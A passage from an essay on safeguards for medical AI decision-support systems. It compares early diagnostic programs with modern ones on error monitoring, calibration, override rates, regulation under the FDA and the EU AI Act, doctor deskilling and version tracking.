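| Wrong diagnoses in old records carry over into new advice | Comparing diagnoses with operations, post-mortems or heart catheterisation | AI Act rules on data quality and on outputs that feed back into a system's later learning; FDA review of regulated devices | Partly. Makers must test accuracy, but exempt US software avoids device review |
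| The mix of diseases changes | Recounting cases in the clinic, as Warner's team did | Monitoring after sale; plans for controlled changes | Partly. European makers must monitor their products; US duties depend on the device, and hospitals need not always check local accuracy |
| Nobody notices a fault | A doctor reads the output before acting | A basis the doctor can review; override controls; awareness of automation bias | No general duty to measure how many errors users catch |
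| Nobody takes responsibility | The doctor keeps the final decision | Trained overseers with authority under the AI Act; liability law | No. Hospitals must assign the task, but need not test whether the checking happens |
| Doctors lose skill | Teaching; use by qualified practitioners | Training in how to use the system | No general duty to test doctors without the machine |

Rules are stricter about the machine than about the people who use it, partly because regulators' powers are limited. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (2020) notes that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so it does not oversee doctors' training. It can require a company to train the users of its product. It did so for IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease, whose users had to learn to take good photographs of the eye. The article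 suggests that regulators could also require periodic retraining, or a review of usage figures to see whether treatment patterns are drifting.

Teaching someone to operate a system does not ensure that he can work without it. A staff member can take perfect photographs for IDx-DR and still be unable to recognise disease in them. In the Polish colonoscopy study, researchers went looking for a change in unaided detection and found that it had fallen. A hospital that wanted to know whether the same was happening to its own doctors would have to organise the test itself.

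The row on changed incidence shows more progress. Ledley and Lusted could only warn that the statistics would go out of date. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes the same problem in current systems. Their performance can change when patients, equipment or the frequency of disease changes, even if the model has not. It recommends tracking accuracy, calibration (whether events given a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time) and how often people override the system. Checking calibration could have revealed that a program was counting one finding twice.

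If doctors override two recommendations in 100, the program may be very good or the doctors may have stopped checking. To interpret the override rate, a hospital also needs to know how many recommendations were wrong. It could estimate that number by having specialists review a random sample of cases without seeing the program's answers.

### How far the comparison holds

Most early systems stayed in the laboratory or ran in a few hospitals, so a fault had limited reach. Someone who builds medical AI today could therefore object that safeguards for a punched-card program have little to teach about a product that thousands of hospitals use. But people had recognised the problem of scale by 1996, when Laurie Mango, of a company that made one of the smear-reading systems, told the FDA workshop that Americans had more than 50 million smears a year, so failure on even a rare abnormality could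 affect tens of thousands of women. A fault repeated that widely is easier to find, though, for anyone who has the national results.

A stronger objection is that modern programs are opaque. Warner and colleagues published their whole table, so a doctor with enough patience could repeat the calculation by hand. Nobody can do that with a modern image-reading program, which depends on millions of numerical settings that have no medical meaning individually. An explanation produced afterwards may be easy to read but inaccurate about how the program reached its answer. Rules that rely on someone reviewing the basis for a recommendation therefore suit the older kind of program better. However, few busy doctors in 1961 would have repeated the arithmetic, and checking it would not have revealed a wrong frequency in the table.

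The Leeds team could assemble test cases for seven kinds of abdominal pain, but a chatbot will answer almost any question, so a panel of cases can cover only a small part of what doctors might ask. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* warns that such systems still invent information, even when they can look up documents. Szolovits and Pauker had counted on the specialist to recognise a bad suggestion, but an invented fact in a fluent paragraph is harder to spot than a nonsensical line on a printout.

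These differences matter less for the people who use the machines. A doctor today has no more hours in the day than one in 1979, and is just as likely to trust a machine that has been right the last hundred times. The old experiments and accidents are therefore a better guide to whether people will catch errors than to how engineers should test the machines.

The older safeguards need to change most in how they handle updates. A hospital in the 1970s would usually have known when its program changed, because somebody had to load the new version. A supplier can now change a program overnight in every hospital that uses it. A hospital would need a record of which version of a program produced the advice on each patient, just as a pharmacist can look up where a faulty batch of a drug went.
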